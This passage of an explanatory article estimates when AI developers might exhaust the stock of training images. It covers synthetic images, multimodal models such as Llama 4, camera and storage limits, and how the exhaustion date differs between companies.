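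Other choices use up images faster. A small model trained on a lot of data costs less to run than a large one of the same ability, so developers of popular products often use more data than the square-root rule recommends. Villalobos and colleagues considered five times as much data per parameter a reasonable choice for text models, or about 2.2 times as much data for the same compute. This made their date for text one year earlier. At 22% growth, it would make the date for images six to seven years earlier.

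### Generated images

Generated images could postpone the date indefinitely if they were as useful as photographs, but developers disagree about training on them. Alibaba's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding synthetic pictures from the third stage of training onward. Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* warns that AI-generated pictures distort the natural mix of images and make training harder.

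Claims about synthetic images may refer to different kinds of picture. *Lens* and *Ovis-Image* both use software to draw text onto backgrounds, so that their models learn to spell. These pictures cost almost nothing to make, and their captions are exactly correct. A generated photograph of a street may not match its caption, and tests suggest that generated photographs do no harm when mixed with real ones but can't replace them.

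Synthetic images remove specific shortages, such as legible text in many fonts, but they don't add to the supply of new photographs. They can also shrink the usable stock if developers have to filter them out of web collections.

### Image models inside general models

Fewer developers now train a model on images alone. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes two general models that read text and images. The smaller one trained on 821.6 million samples of visual data over six stages, and the developers measure the largest stage in tokens, at about 850 billion. Epoch AI's table lists the training data for Meta's Llama 4 as 30 trillion data points, with no separate count of images. Forecasters have to guess D for models like these.

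If a tenth of the 30 trillion data points were image tokens, at 256 tokens per image, the training set would have held about 12 billion images in 2025. According to *AI in 2030*, datasets for general-purpose models recently grew 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, and with the same image share, the number of images in the training set would equal a stock of 10 trillion in about 2032. If images made up 40% of the tokens, the year would be 2031.

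These dates are as early as the ones for text, and for the same reason. They depend on developers keeping the share of images constant as they run out of text. In experiments so far, image tokens have done little to improve a model's general language ability, which gives developers a reason to let the share fall. They also have a reason to raise it if they want models that watch video or control robots. Past image datasets don't reflect either choice, so extrapolating from them provides little information about general models.

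### Cameras that could record far more

In the comments on the online version of *Trends in training dataset sizes*, one reader called the supply of vision data "nearly unbounded", unlike text. Another replied that video is limited too. The capacity of cameras gives the first reader's view some support. Keeping one second of every 10,000 that the image sensors made in 2020 could record in a year would yield 20 trillion images, twice the present stock of photographs.

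Storage is one obstacle, because at 0.2 megabytes a second the full recording would fill about 40 billion terabytes. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate that the world creates, captures or copies 33 billion terabytes of data a year. So a developer would have to choose the useful seconds while recording, before knowing what a future model needs.

Permission is another obstacle, because most of those cameras are in people's phones and homes. Villalobos and colleagues wrote that recording everyone's calls and messages to collect more text would go far beyond what the public would accept, and continuous video is more intrusive. Cars, farm machines, factory robots and satellites are easier sources because their owners already record for other purposes. They can supply huge numbers of images, but limited to subjects such as roads, fields and factory floors.

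A company can also pay for the pictures it lacks, since a person with a camera can take a useful one in seconds. Paying for new text is hard because 10 million people writing full time for a year would produce only about 70 trillion words, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars by Villalobos and colleagues' estimate.

### Whether "running out" is the right description

After the exhaustion date, training sets could no longer grow faster than the stock of images. Developers could still train on every existing image again, because training does not use images up. In Epoch AI's projections, dataset growth slows as datasets approach the size of the stock, then continues at the stock's own pace, a few percent a year. The 2022 summary describes the date as a possible point at which data replaces compute as the limit on models.

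Models could still improve after the data runs out, but they would need more compute. Villalobos and colleagues calculated the effect of enlarging models while text stayed fixed at 300 trillion tokens. The gains matched those from up to a hundredfold increase in compute under normal conditions, but took a hundred to a thousand times more compute to obtain. Models would keep improving, at a slowing rate, for another three to six years. Nobody has published the same calculation for images.

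As good images become scarce relative to compute, developers are also more likely to face gradually rising costs than a sudden shortage. They can loosen their filters, write new captions, repeat pictures more often and buy access to private collections. Each step adds images that are somewhat less useful or more expensive than the last. The usable stock therefore grows as developers become willing to pay more, and a formula with a fixed S leaves out this growth.

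The idea of "running out" fits particular pools of images much better than all the world's photographs. The 100 billion pairs in Google DeepMind's experiment equal about three-quarters of Photutorial's estimate for Google's whole image index. Both numbers are rough, and the pairs may include some images more than once, but they suggest that a large developer can already train on a large share of the open web's captioned pictures. Further growth from the open web would depend on new pages or pictures without captions.

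The date also differs between companies. Tencent's researchers kept nearly 5 billion of the 10 billion images they had collected. If their dataset grew by 22% a year and the pool grew by 8%, the dataset would overtake the pool in about six years. Meta trained Xray-Visual on about 26 billion images and videos from a pool of over 100 billion, which would last about 11 years at the same growth rates. Meta can also draw on more of its users' posts when it needs them.
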